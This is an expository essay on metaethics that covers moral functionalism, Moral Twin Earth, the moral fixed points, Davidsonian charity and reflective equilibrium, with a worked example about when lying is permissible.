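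The functionalist definition does explain why two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, as nearly all moral philosophers accept. If one broken promise was wrong and another wasn't, there must be some further difference between them, such as an emergency. This is because, on the functionalist definition, the non-moral facts settle which properties fit the pattern and which acts have them.

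The main rival view, associated with G. E. Moore, is that wrongness is a property we can describe only in moral terms. Jackson and Pettit ask how English speakers could all have attached the word "good" to the same property of this kind, and how anyone could find out that the Croatian phrase "moralno dobro" picks out that property too. On their own view, a translator can check whether Croatian speakers apply the phrase to similar acts, reason with it in similar ways and respond to it similarly.

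### From present beliefs to mature folk morality

Folk morality as it stands can't do the job, because parts of it conflict. People's first reactions to variations on the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one, often contradict each other. No properties can satisfy an inconsistent description. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, points out that anyone who attributes an inconsistent theory to ordinary people is therefore committed to an error theory. (The "Canberra Plan" is a nickname for this way of analysing concepts.)

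Robinson also explains why the folk theory would be hard to write down. One could collect the truisms people repeat, but some of these come from religion or popular philosophy and have little effect on how people apply moral words. Watching how people use the words would be more reliable, but it would take a great many researchers. Philosophers usually ask instead what it would be correct to say about an imagined case, but the answers can reflect the speaker's theories as much as her habits. All of these methods also depend on the assumption that ordinary people agree in how they use moral words.

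Mature folk morality is supposed to solve the problem of conflict. It is the morality people would reach after debate and criticism, perhaps through reflective equilibrium. Robinson quotes Jackson's 1998 description of it as where folk morality "will end up", or would if people kept at it and didn't become extinct too soon, and notes that Jackson also speaks of how it should evolve. But folk morality might not evolve as it should. Propaganda or exhaustion might end a debate in a consensus that Robinson would call "bogus", so a functionalist needs to say which ways of changing people's minds count. She also needs to show that ordinary speakers are already committed to those standards. Otherwise the mature theory would describe what some future people will mean by "wrong", not what we mean by it now.

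This is a serious difficulty. If the standards for good debate include moral ones, such as listening to the enslaved as well as their owners, we need to know some moral truths before we can identify the mature theory. But if the standards are only consistency and factual accuracy, it is much less clear that everyone would come to agree.

Jackson and Pettit don't promise that everyone would agree. Their optimistic answer is that careful argument will eventually produce substantial agreement about the key clauses. They observe that philosophers who publish books on ethics presumably hope to convince somebody. Their pessimistic answer is that we may end up with several consistent theories that are alike in many ways but differ enough that "wrong" doesn't mean exactly the same in all of them. Jackson and Pettit accept that this may happen, or that there may be some indeterminacy.

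One natural objection is that "wrong" keeps the same meaning while we argue about which acts are wrong, so the answers can't be part of its meaning. Defenders of this view reply by asking what else could determine that meaning. Intending to mean whatever other people mean isn't enough. Someone who hears that a boxer lost "on a TKO" can accept this as true with only a rough idea of what a TKO is, and she would still have good reason to ask what one is.

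Under moral functionalism, present agreement on a moral belief is evidence of what people would agree on after a long debate. Nearly everyone condemns breaking promises for convenience, and this is evidence that it is wrong because the belief is so likely to survive criticism. The belief is connected to many others, about trust, fairness and respect, and few people can think of anything that would lead them to give it up. On disputed questions, such as whether a promise obtained by fraud is binding, the theory describes what would make an answer correct but doesn't provide the answer, which depends on where a long debate would end.

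### Whether useful words must refer to something

Even a mature network of beliefs might describe nothing real, as the beliefs about witches did. Jackson and Pettit think moral words are too useful to refer to nothing. They compare these words to the platform numbers at Penn Station in New York, which help people find trains because each number picks out a platform.

They say that moral words can help people settle their conflicts only if three things are true. Promoting certain properties must benefit people who live in communities. People must be able to reason about those properties. And believing that an act has one of them must tend to affect what people do. These conditions match the input, internal-role and output clauses, so if they hold, something comes close to filling the roles in folk morality.

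The argument is weaker than the comparison with platforms suggests. Belief in a god who punishes cheats could also help strangers cooperate, whether or not the god existed. Similarly, people's shared beliefs and expectations might explain why moral talk helps, without any property of wrongness. Moral talk may also benefit some people and not others. For example, a slave society's ideas of loyalty and obedience may have kept it running smoothly for the people who wrote its laws.

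Physicists once held that atoms couldn't be split, and when they learned otherwise they dropped indivisibility from the meaning of "atom" and kept the word. Jackson and Pettit suggest treating moral words the same way if some part of folk morality turns out to require something that doesn't exist. An error theorist can reply that if we dropped magical powers from the meaning of "witch", the word would mean a woman whose neighbours disliked her. Whether we have corrected a concept or replaced it depends on how central the dropped part was. If most people's idea of wrongness requires a demand that doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes, dropping that requirement could leave us with something too different to be what they were worried about.

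### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water". Most people who consider the example say that the word means something different there, so a visitor from Earth who says "that isn't water" doesn't contradict the locals.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the story to moral words in 1991. Suppose that what people on Earth call "right" depends ultimately on an act's consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, people are a little more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy, and what they call "right" depends on duties that hold whatever the consequences. People on both planets use the word to decide what to do and whom to blame. A visitor from Earth says it is right to break a particular promise in order to do slightly more good, and her host says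 it isn't. Unlike the visitor who talks about water, she seems to disagree with the locals.

Horgan and Timmons first directed this example at theories on which moral words refer to whatever property causes people to use them. They later applied it to Jackson's functionalism. On this view, if people on the two planets would reach different mature moralities, their moral words have different meanings, and the visitor and her host may both be speaking the truth. The functionalist then has to say that they are talking past each other, although almost nobody would describe the conversation that way.

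Jackson and Pettit reply that every theory of moral language has to allow for this possibility, since it is always an empirical question whether two people mean the same thing by a word. They add that overlapping meanings would still allow real disagreement on many issues. That is fair, but it helps least with the disputes that mature moralities would leave unresolved, which are the ones people care about most and which, under the theory, may be merely verbal.

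Robinson tries to describe the disagreement that remains when people use different moral concepts. He imagines two people arguing about whether their hotel room has a sofa, when it contains only a divan. They know what is in the room and differ only about what to call it. He then imagines two people arguing about voluntary euthanasia, one whose concept of what is right makes human life sacrosanct and another whose concept centres on well-being and autonomy. On a simple account, they too differ only about words, but their argument doesn't feel that way. He calls it a quasi-disagreement, meaning that the speakers are in conflict even though their claims don't contradict each other, and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to say who is right.

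McPherson and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Ethics and the Methodology of Normative Inquiry*, mention a possible explanation of such conflicts. People sometimes use a word to press for a particular way of using it, which philosophers call metalinguistic negotiation. Calling an act "wrong" affects whom people blame and what they make illegal, so the use of the word is worth arguing over. This seems a good explanation of why the argument about euthanasia matters when the one about the sofa doesn't. But if two groups are negotiating over what "wrong" should mean, knowing what each currently means by it won't settle their dispute.

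### Moral claims that might be true by concept

In 2014 Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau made the bolder proposal that some moral claims are conceptual truths, true because of the concepts they contain, much as it is true that unmarried men are bachelors. They call these claims the moral fixed points. Examples include that it is wrong to kill other people for recreation, and that there is some moral reason to help someone in distress when helping is easy and requires very little sacrifice. Their list also includes a version of this report's running example, that it is wrong to break a promise simply for convenience when someone is relying on it. By "wrong" they mean that there is a moral reason against the act, which other considerations might outweigh.

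Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that a set of rules without enough of these claims would be some other kind of code, not a mistaken morality, just as a game without a ball or a goal wouldn't be football. They also point out that people are bewildered when someone denies a fixed point, and that if such claims are true, they seem to be necessarily true and knowable just by thinking about them. If all this is right, the argument from promises doesn't need the reliability premise, because anyone who understands "wrong" and "promise" well enough has what she needs to see that the conclusion is true.

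It also follows that an error theorist, who denies every claim on the list, has some conceptual deficiency. Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, finds this hard to believe. Error theorists typically agree with realists about what moral words mean but disagree about whether anything in the world fits them. Many at first find the fixed points as evident as everyone else does. They look for a theory that would vindicate these intuitions, and give up the intuitions only after each theory they try seems unacceptable. Ingram sees nothing wrong with that procedure, which philosophers also use when they question free will or the reality of time.

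Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, defends the original proposal by distinguishing between grasping a moral truth intuitively and accepting it in theory. He holds that an error theorist recognises at once that torturing children for fun is wrong, but her views about what exists keep her from accepting this when she does philosophy. He suggests that her deficiency may be "meta-conceptual", since she can apply the concept of wrongness well and goes wrong only when she theorises about it. This is a more plausible description of error theorists, but it means granting that they have the concept. It also assumes that their arguments are mistaken, which is the point at issue.

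Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, offer a better diagnosis. They imagine a Christian who thinks it is part of her faith that God rewards benevolence. She may be right that no faith without this belief would count as Christianity. But it can't be a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, because it isn't a conceptual truth that God exists. The conceptual truth is at most that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. In the same way, the concepts involved might guarantee that if anything is wrong, killing for recreation is wrong, which an error theorist can accept.

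We don't need to add "if anything is a bachelor" before saying that unmarried men are bachelors. According to Evers and Streumer, this is because being a bachelor requires nothing more than being an unmarried man, whereas for a recreational killing to be wrong, there must also be such a thing as wrongness. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could deny this and say that once the killing has taken place, nothing more is needed for the concept "wrong" to apply to it.

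Evers and Streumer respond by imagining an anti-moralist. He has a concept that guides his conduct and blame just as "wrong" guides ours, but he thinks it is a conceptual truth that this concept applies to anyone who stops a recreational killing. If a concept can apply simply because acts of the relevant sort occur, his concept is as sound as ours. We can call him irrational, but he will have his own version of "irrational" too. Most realists would reply that wrongness is a real feature of acts and the property he ascribes isn't, but someone who thinks the relevant acts are enough can't give that reply.

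The conditional version is still informative. The undecided person described earlier gave 40% to the view that breaking promises for convenience is wrong, 40% to the view that it is acceptable, and 20% to error theory. Suppose she becomes convinced that if anything is wrong, this is. She can rule out the second view, and if she keeps the other two in the same proportion, she should now give about 67% to its being wrong and 33% to error theory. She has learned a lot about promises by studying the concept, but error theory is now more credible to her than before.

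The fixed points are more than definitions, but they don't cover most of what people disagree about. One is that it is wrong to impose severe burdens on others simply because of their physical appearance. A slaveholder could accept this and say he had other reasons, such as a theory about which people were fit to govern themselves. He could also accept the claim about killing a fellow person but dispute who counts as a person.

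### Interpretation and charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson had an argument that would apply to any speakers, whatever their morality. A linguist might arrive among people whose language nobody has translated and notice that they say "blek" when it rains. She would naturally suppose that "blek" means "it's raining", but this assumes that they can usually tell when it is raining. If they believed it was dry whenever it rained, the same evidence would suggest that "blek" means "it's dry". To discover what they mean, she has to assume something about their beliefs, because she can't discover those beliefs without already knowing what they mean. Davidson thought she could only get started by assuming that most of their beliefs are true, an assumption he called "charity" and described in 1974 as "forced on us".

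People can still make mistakes. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. The two kinds of boat differ in the position of the smaller mast. He may have misjudged where that mast is, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can ask which it is only because you already agree about much else, including that there is a boat.

Davidson later extended this reasoning to values. Suppose the linguist finds a word that people apply to acts of cruelty. They use it with admiration, teach their children to earn it, and feel ashamed when they fall short. She would be mistranslating the word if she rendered it as "wrong". To identify a community's word for "wrong", she needs to find people using it to criticise and discourage, and probably applying it to some of the things she would criticise herself. On this argument, we could never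 recognise a community whose views about what is wrong were wholly mistaken.

However, the linguist has found only that the speakers' beliefs mostly agree with hers, and she and the speakers might all be mistaken. Davidson replied that an interpreter who knew everything about the world would have to use the same method, and would find that the speakers mostly agreed with her. He also argued that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever regularly causes it, so beliefs caused by rain are about rain. This second argument is convincing for rain but much harder to apply to wrongness, because there is no agreed account of how wrongness could cause a belief.

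A more basic problem is that most of people's beliefs can be true even if they are mistaken about an entire subject. A historian can translate seventeenth-century accusations of witchcraft while thinking every one of them false, because she and the accusers agree about cows, milk, illness and old women. Error theorists can likewise say that we understand moral claims because we share many other beliefs, even though the moral claims are false.

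The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed in 1973 that interpreters should aim to make people intelligible, not simply to make them right. Sometimes the most sensible interpretation treats people as having made an error that anybody in their position might have made. Grandy's rule seems better than charity, and it removes most of the support that charity might give to ordinary moral beliefs. A slaveholder's false belief that slavery is permissible, for example, is easy to understand. Davidson's argument still shows that people who have a concept of wrongness must share some of our uses of it, but this supports a few platitudes at most.

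### What speakers take on when they make promises

In *Speech and Morality* (2014), Cuneo argues from the fact that people do things by speaking. When someone tells her neighbour "I'll drive you to the hospital on Friday", she makes a promise, whereas a parrot producing the same sounds would not. Cuneo explains this by saying that the speaker takes on an obligation to drive and gives her neighbour a right to expect it. Similarly, someone who asserts that the road is open becomes answerable to her listener for its being open. Cuneo argues that some of these rights and obligations are moral, so nobody could make promises or assertions if there were no moral facts. Since people do make them, he concludes that there are moral facts, and that an error theorist relies on such facts even when she asserts that there are none.

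John Searle used promises in a similar way in 1964 to try to derive an "ought" from an "is". Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars". From this Searle infers that Jones has promised to pay, then that he has placed himself under an obligation, then that he is under an obligation, and finally that he ought to pay. If every step is sound, the argument goes from a fact about what Jones said to a conclusion about what Jones ought to do, which seems impossible if Hume's point is correct.

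However, practices can create obligations that nobody has any moral reason to honour. Under the old codes of duelling, a gentleman who received a proper challenge was obliged to fight. We can describe this obligation accurately, and say which words created it, while believing that he ought to have refused. R. M. Hare made a similar objection to Searle, arguing that only someone who already accepts the moral principle behind the institution of promising can infer "he ought" from "he promised".

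Cuneo rejects the possibility that the norms of speech are real but, like the rules of chess, not moral. Someone who makes a promise she doesn't intend to keep not only breaks a rule but also wrongs the person who relied on her, and that person may rightly blame her. Most of us would agree, but an error theorist wouldn't. In her view, promising works as long as people treat each other as having rights and obligations, whether or not they really have them.

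Commands give some support to her account. A slaveholder who told a slave to fetch water gave an order. If giving an order required a genuine right to tell the other person what to do, he must have had that right. He didn't, so orders, at least, can work when people merely enforce an authority that the speaker lacks. Promises may be different, since the obligation falls on the speaker, who has chosen it. But someone who thinks so needs an argument about promises in particular, and can't rely on the general claim that speech requires moral facts.

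Cuneo's argument is more relevant to the original question than the others, because it concerns the obligations of people who give their word. It could explain why promises matter even for someone who would rather they didn't. But it shows very little about right and wrong beyond truthfulness and keeping one's word.

### The comparison with grammar

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared the study of people's sense of justice to the study of grammar. English speakers know at once that "the red big house" sounds odd, though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. A linguist works out the rule from what they accept and reject. An essay in The New York Review of Books similarly describes moral philosophy as a search for the general principles behind moral beliefs that seem unconnected. The comparison with grammar helps explain how someone can forgive a friend for one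 missed dinner but not another without being able to state the difference.

This approach could produce far more content than the arguments from meaning. A complete moral grammar would predict what people will say about cases they have never considered, just as a grammar of English covers sentences that nobody has yet spoken. It might settle some disputes by showing that one side had misapplied a rule both sides follow.

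Thomas Nagel pointed out the limit of the analogy in a 1973 article on Rawls. Whatever native speakers agree on is English, but what people agree in condemning need not be wrong. If all English speakers started saying "the red big house", it would become correct English, but slavery would not become permissible if a society came to approve of it. Rawls himself had noticed a similar difference. People may decide to change their moral judgements when they see the principles behind them, whereas few people change how they speak because a linguist has described it.

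Linguists do recognise some errors, because tired or distracted speakers produce sentences that they would correct on hearing them again. Similarly, a person who excuses her friend for something she would condemn in a stranger may be violating a rule she accepts. So a moral grammar can support criticism of individual judgements but not of the rules themselves. The simple relativist described earlier may not mind this, since she thinks morality is like language in this respect. Everyone else needs a further reason to think that the rules people follow are the right ones.

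### Whether to keep the moral words we have

J. L. Austin, a leading figure in the ordinary-language philosophy of the 1950s, thought everyday words deserved close attention because they contain the distinctions that many generations have found worth drawing. Suppose you mean to shoot your own donkey. If you shoot your neighbour's because you think it is yours, you have shot it by mistake. If you aim at your own, but the animals move as you fire and you hit your neighbour's, you have shot it by accident. Most people have never thought about the difference between these phrases, but they draw it correctly, and it affects how much they would blame you.

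Ernest Gellner attacked this kind of philosophy in *Words and Things* (1959). He thought its practitioners moved too easily from the fact that people use an expression to the conclusion that there is nothing wrong with what they say. A society that believes in witchcraft has a rich vocabulary for it, and its members may use the words with great skill. Herbert Marcuse's criticism in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) was more political. He argued that governments, employers and advertisers have already shaped ordinary language in modern societies, and gave phrases such as "clean bomb" as examples. In his view, philosophers who accept that language as their standard cannot say what is wrong with it.

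Gellner's best illustration comes from a later essay, *Concepts and Society* (1962). He invented the word "boble", which people in an imaginary society apply to anyone who is upright, brave and generous. They also apply it to anyone who holds a certain office, whatever that person is like. The privileged class gains the prestige of these virtues without having to practise them. A charitable interpreter might conclude that the word has two meanings, and would then miss that the class gains this prestige only while people confuse them. The example is a problem for Davidson's approach as well as Austin's, because an interpreter who is determined to find people speaking sensibly is less likely to notice such a word.

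Austin had said that ordinary language is "not the last word", only the first. The charge is also less damaging than it looks because ordinary language has plenty of words for criticizing what people do. When abolitionists called slavery man-stealing, they were asking people to apply an old idea of theft to a case that custom had exempted. But sometimes the word people need doesn't exist. Before activists in the United States began to use the phrase "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, women who experienced it had only words like "flirting", which made it sound harmless, so studying how people then spoke would not have revealed the wrong very clearly.

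McPherson and Plunkett ask whether moral inquiry should stick with ordinary concepts or introduce new ones. One reason to stick with ordinary concepts is that we might otherwise change the subject. Someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat wants an answer to that question, not to a philosopher's tidier substitute. But what she cares about may change as she learns more. McPherson and Plunkett imagine a man who cares a great deal about what is morally wrong, then comes to believe that the concept of moral wrongness is an instrument of the ruling class. He might reasonably want a different concept that keeps what was worth caring about in the old one.

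Ordinary concepts also carry knowledge that people can't easily put into words. Children who are brought up decently learn what is fair from countless small corrections. If a philosopher replaced "fair" with a precise definition, she might lose most of what they know. This could support being as cautious about concepts as Edmund Burke was about political institutions, changing them slowly and distrusting anyone who proposes a conceptual revolution. But the same training can also pass on ideology, because people who learn what is fair from an unjust society may learn to see many of its injustices as fair.

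McPherson and Plunkett note that ideology might distort people's intuitions about what falls under a concept without affecting the concept itself. If slaveholders, for example, had a sound concept of theft but failed to apply it to slavery, their critics could keep the word and correct its application. With "boble," however, the confusion is part of how the word works, so people would do better to replace it with separate words for the virtue and the office.

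New definitions can also mislead. In *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Ronald Dworkin stipulated that "morality" is the study of how we must treat other people. On this definition, the suffering of many animals doesn't directly give us any moral reasons, though it may give us weighty reasons of another sort. McPherson and Plunkett worry that readers will still associate "moral" with what matters most, and so will conclude that reasons that aren't "moral" aren't very important. Someone who wants to reform moral language therefore has to watch for habits that survive the new definition. She also has to decide which old habits to preserve, which requires some view about whose interests count that she can't get from a dictionary.

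## Reflective equilibrium, which treats ordinary judgements as a revisable starting point

Anyone who wants to work out whose interests count, or when it is wrong to lie, has to start from some moral judgements, even if she suspects that several of them are mistaken. Reflective equilibrium is a method for using those judgements without trusting them completely. The name also refers to the method's goal, a state in which her judgements agree with the principles she uses to explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. Philosophers who support a principle with arguments and examples are probably using it, even if they don't name it.

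### From logic to ethics

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the basic procedure in the 1950s while writing about logic. We defend a particular inference by showing that it follows an accepted rule, but then we have to justify the rule. Goodman answered that a good rule fits the inferences we are willing to make. If it permits an inference we can't accept, we amend the rule. If an inference breaks a rule we aren't willing to amend, we give up the inference. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä explain in *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), he admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous. In his view, the agreement between rules and inferences was "the only justification needed for either".

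John Rawls adapted the procedure to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and gave it its name. With an addition by Norman Daniels, it has four steps:

1. Filter your moral judgements, keeping those you made in good conditions.
2. Look for principles that would explain the judgements you have kept.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise one or the other until they agree.
4. Compare your principles with rival ones, and test them against philosophical arguments and your other beliefs about people and the world. Revise again if necessary.

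Rawls starts from considered judgements, those people make when they have the ability, opportunity and desire to reach the right answer. This excludes judgements from anyone who doesn't know the relevant facts, is frightened or upset, or stands to gain from one answer. Rawls wrote in 1974 that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, so these include both the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust and a verdict on one employer's decision.

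Someone who stops after the third step, having made only small corrections, has reached narrow reflective equilibrium. Like the moral grammar described earlier, this mostly puts in order what she already thought. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, observes that such a person would have little reply if asked to justify her principles, since they just express the opinions she started with.

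Wide reflective equilibrium includes the fourth step and allows much larger changes. Rawls described it as considering every principle that a person might plausibly adjust her judgements to fit, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments. He doubted that anyone could do this, and in his book he compared his theory of justice with only a few familiar rivals.

In an influential 1979 article, Daniels emphasised the role of background theories. Rawls, for example, thought people were fundamentally separate, so that a benefit to one doesn't make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between people were much less important. Someone who agrees with Parfit will find it easier to accept utilitarianism, which allows one person's gains to outweigh another's losses. Her view of what a person is can therefore give her a reason to prefer one principle of justice, even if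 its rival fits her judgements about justice equally well.

### An example about lying

Suppose a woman begins with the principle that it is always wrong to lie, but also has four considered judgements about particular cases. She thinks it would be fine to lie to a murderer who asks where her friend is hiding, and to tell another friend that she enjoyed his play when she found it dreadful. She also thinks that a car dealer must not lie to a customer about the brakes, and that a doctor must not lie to a dying patient who asks how long he has, even if no treatment would help and the truth will only make him miserable.

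Her principle conflicts with her judgements about the murderer and the play. Immanuel Kant accepted the principle and concluded that it would be wrong to lie even to the murderer. She could do the same, but she is much surer of her judgement about the murderer than of the principle, so she gives up the principle.

She replaces it with a "less harm" principle, that lying is wrong unless it does less harm than telling the truth. This explains three of her judgements, but it would allow the doctor to lie. So she tries a "misuse" principle, that lying is wrong unless the other person would use the truth to do something seriously wrong. This requires the doctor to be honest, but it also requires her to be honest when her friend asks about his play.

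| Principle | Murderer: she may lie | Play: she may lie | Brakes: the dealer may not lie | Patient: the doctor may not lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lie | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Less harm | Fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Misuse | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |

The less-harm and misuse principles each conflict with one judgement, so she can't choose between them by counting conflicts. She has to ask whether she is surer about the doctor or about the play. When she compares the two cases, she notices that in both a man has asked for an honest answer and someone else has decided that he can't cope with it. Her friend may also be about to spend a year writing another play. She concludes that she was wrong about the kind falsehood and should look for something to say that is both encouraging and true. She has given up a judgement even though it passed the filter at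 the start.

She then widens her search to background theories. One is that people are entitled to make the important decisions about their own lives. Lying to the patient or the playwright interferes with those decisions. Lying to the murderer interferes with a decision about someone else's life, which he has no right to make. The theory therefore explains an exception that she had added to her principle only to fit the case.

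This adds support only if she has reasons to accept the theory apart from her judgements about lying. Daniels made this a rule, which philosophers call the independence constraint. Her judgements about forced marriage and compulsory medical treatment might support the theory independently. But if she believes the theory only because she thinks doctors shouldn't lie to their patients, she is counting the same judgement twice.

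D. W. Haslett objected that people could get round the rule by holding back some judgements at the narrow stage and then presenting them as fresh support. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, replies that the rule already forbids this, because any judgement that bears directly on the principle belongs with the judgements about the principle and can't be saved for later. Michael DePaul thinks the rule is unnecessary, because someone who made up her background beliefs to suit her moral judgements wouldn't be following the method anyway. But people can do this without realising it. The woman designed the misuse principle to fit a handful of cases, so it is hardly surprising that it fits most of them, and she needs some other reason to think it will hold for cases she hasn't considered.

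Another careful person might have reached a different equilibrium by keeping the judgement about the play and adding an exception for trivial matters, or by deciding that the doctor's lie would be a kindness. Rawls accepted that even the same person might reach different equilibria, depending on the judgements she starts with and how her reflection proceeds.

### What the method assumes about ordinary judgement

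The woman's procedure makes sense only if her judgements had some credibility to begin with, if being calm and informed improved them, if making them fit together added support, and if she was free to revise any of them. Defenders of the method interpret these assumptions differently. Kauppinen and Hirvelä's scheme of the choices involved generates 256 versions of the method.

Most defenders of reflective equilibrium give considered judgements at least a modest credibility before any principle supports them. Knight uses the example of his own judgement that no fellow citizen should starve when this is avoidable. He thinks the judgement can be included at the start because it seems plausible to him, though it may be rejected later. He doesn't think facts such as that starvation is painful and eventually fatal are evidence for the moral claim on their own. Catherine Elgin is more protective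 of initial judgements, and thinks we need a reason to give one up. DePaul gives them no priority over judgements that people form later, since someone who reads Marx or Nietzsche may reasonably come away with an entirely different outlook.

Excluding moral judgements made while drunk is uncontroversial, but some of Rawls's other filters are not. He discarded judgements that people make hesitantly. Knight imagines someone who is firmly convinced that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism, and who believes less firmly in privacy, public trials and limits on detention without trial. If this person drops every judgement he is unsure about, only the conviction about terrorism remains, and his principles will permit almost any violation of civil rights. It seems better to include hesitant judgements and reject them later if they turn out to have little support. Knight once also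 excluded judgements that rest on factual or logical errors, but he later dropped this requirement because people can disagree about what counts as an error, and he thinks they should settle that during the process.

The rule against having a personal stake causes more trouble. As McPherson points out in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, it would make us discount what oppressed people think about their own oppression, because they stand to gain from ending it. In a slave society, it would exclude the judgements of the enslaved along with those of the slaveholders. Knight notices a similar problem for philosophers who write about economic justice, since almost any principle would affect their incomes. He suggests that they take particular care before rejecting a principle that would leave them worse off. This is more sensible than excluding everyone with a stake,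 because it guards against the slaveholders' bias without discounting what the enslaved think.

Most philosophers interpret reflective equilibrium as a form of coherentism, the view that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together, even if none is justified on its own. Knight argues that coherence can't fully explain justification. He imagines two complete sets of moral judgements, principles and background theories, each perfectly coherent, that contradict each other. If someone is justified in accepting one set and not the other, it must be partly because she believes the judgements in it. He concludes that considered judgements have some credibility of their own but can always be revised. Elgin adds that beliefs sometimes fit together only because a person has ignored everything that doesn't fit.

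Goodman's original examples show that a rule can match the inferences people are willing to make and still be wrong. Some gamblers wrongly believe that a roulette wheel is more likely to land on black after a run of reds, and McPherson cites research from 1980 which found that some people continue to endorse this reasoning.

Defenders broadly agree that no particular judgement is exempt from revision. Rawls treated the convictions that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust as "provisional fixed points", which a good theory should match but which we could in principle give up. It is less clear whether the method could do without principles altogether. Some philosophers think ethics is too varied for general principles to capture. On the standard account, someone who agreed with them could never reach an equilibrium, because she would have no principles to balance her judgements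 against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a definition in the index of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* that would let her reach one, because it requires only that a person's judgements at all levels of generality agree with one another.

### Justification, agreement and truth

Suppose the woman has brought all her beliefs about lying into agreement. Their agreement might show that she is justified in holding them, that other people could come to share them, or that it really is wrong to lie about the play.

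The claim that she is justified is the most modest and the easiest to defend. She has considered alternatives and can explain why she gave up two of the views she started with. A jury that weighs all the evidence carefully can be justified in a verdict that turns out to be false, and she could likewise be justified in a false conclusion. David Copp objected that considered judgements are a "drifting" standard, since a person can change her mind when none of the relevant facts have changed. This would be a good objection if the method were meant to make her beliefs true, but what she is justified in believing can reasonably change when she hears a new argument.

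Agreement among people is harder to fit into the method. Rawls wrote in 1971 that, for the purposes of his book, only the views of the author and the reader counted, and that he used other people's opinions "to clear our own heads". Ordinary moral practice therefore plays a fairly small part in the individual version of the method. It supplies most of a person's starting beliefs, and later it may prompt her to check a judgement that few others share.

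The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several public versions of reflective equilibrium. In his later work, Rawls hoped that people with different religions and philosophies would converge on the same liberal political principles, each for their own reasons. While developing a theory of social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provided services to them, and revised the theory in response. Alice Baderin proposes using the public's judgements about particular cases but not their theories. Unlike the public's judgements, those of philosophers who already favour a principle may be shaped by it, which makes them a poor test of it.

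Baderin's proposal gives ordinary judgement an independent role, but it changes the method. If the woman tests her misuse principle against a survey in which most people approve of the kind falsehood, she can revise the principle or disregard the survey, but she can't revise the public's judgement for them, since they haven't compared the play with the doctor's lie as she has. Even if everyone made the same comparisons and agreed, their agreement might still come from a shared upbringing.

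Rawls avoided claiming that the method leads to moral truth. He said in 1974 that we could "bracket the problem of moral truth" and study the moral conceptions that people hold, or would hold in suitable conditions. He described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose any objective moral truths. This protects it from many objections, such as those based on bias and disagreement, which give us reason to doubt that our moral judgements are true but not that we make them. However, as McPherson argues, bracketing the problem only postpones it. Most people who ask whether it is wrong to lie want to know about lying, and even an accurate description of their own moral psychology doesn't answer their question.

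David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), combined the method with moral realism, and held that beliefs in wide reflective equilibrium can be evidence of objective moral truth. On his view, a person in equilibrium also has beliefs about how reliable her moral beliefs are, which draw on her theories about people and the world. So the woman would need to explain why people who think calmly about lying tend to get it right. If her explanation were well supported, the fit among her judgements would be evidence of moral truth as well as of her own consistency. But defenders of the reliability premise had trouble finding such an explanation, and Brink's version has the same problem.

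Knight makes a less ambitious suggestion, that realists can use the method to justify their beliefs while admitting that any of them may be false, and keep them as long as no alternative is more plausible. That is reasonable advice for someone who has to decide what to tell her friend, but it doesn't give her any idea of how likely she is to be right.

### Whether considered judgements are credible

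In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt objected that believing something doesn't make it credible. Making beliefs more coherent improves them only if some of them are already credible, as reports of observations are. Otherwise, he thought, a coherent moral outlook might be no better than a coherent novel, whose consistency is no reason to believe that the events in it happened.

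Knight replies that a considered moral belief is at least weak evidence of its own truth, partly because we can't rule out theories on which moral truth depends on what people believe once they have cleared away distortions. Suppose the woman gives a 10% chance to a theory on which her considered judgements settle what is wrong, and assumes that otherwise they are right only half the time. If she then judges the kind falsehood wrong, her confidence that it is wrong should rise from 50% to 55%. This is a Bayes factor of about 1.2, compared with 9 for someone who answers 90% of moral questions correctly.

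She could reasonably be more confident if she thought that reflection also leads people towards moral facts that don't depend on their beliefs. Knight mentions this possibility too, but Brandt was asking for a reason to believe it. Knight accepts that the evidence is weak and that better evidence would override it, but he argues that Brandt has no moral observations to offer in its place, so weak evidence may be all that anyone has. This gives the woman a reason to prefer her considered judgements to propositions that nobody believes, but it falls far short of showing that people generally get morality right.

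Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made the objection more vivid in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random occasionally. If he is calm, well informed and confident, and has nothing to gain, this is a considered judgement by Rawls's standards. If he then brings all his beliefs into wide reflective equilibrium without making a mistake, he may still hold an utterly unreasonable view. Kelly and McGrath think science does better. If someone with baseless opinions about fruit flies studied them using the best scientific procedures, we would expect him to lose those opinions.

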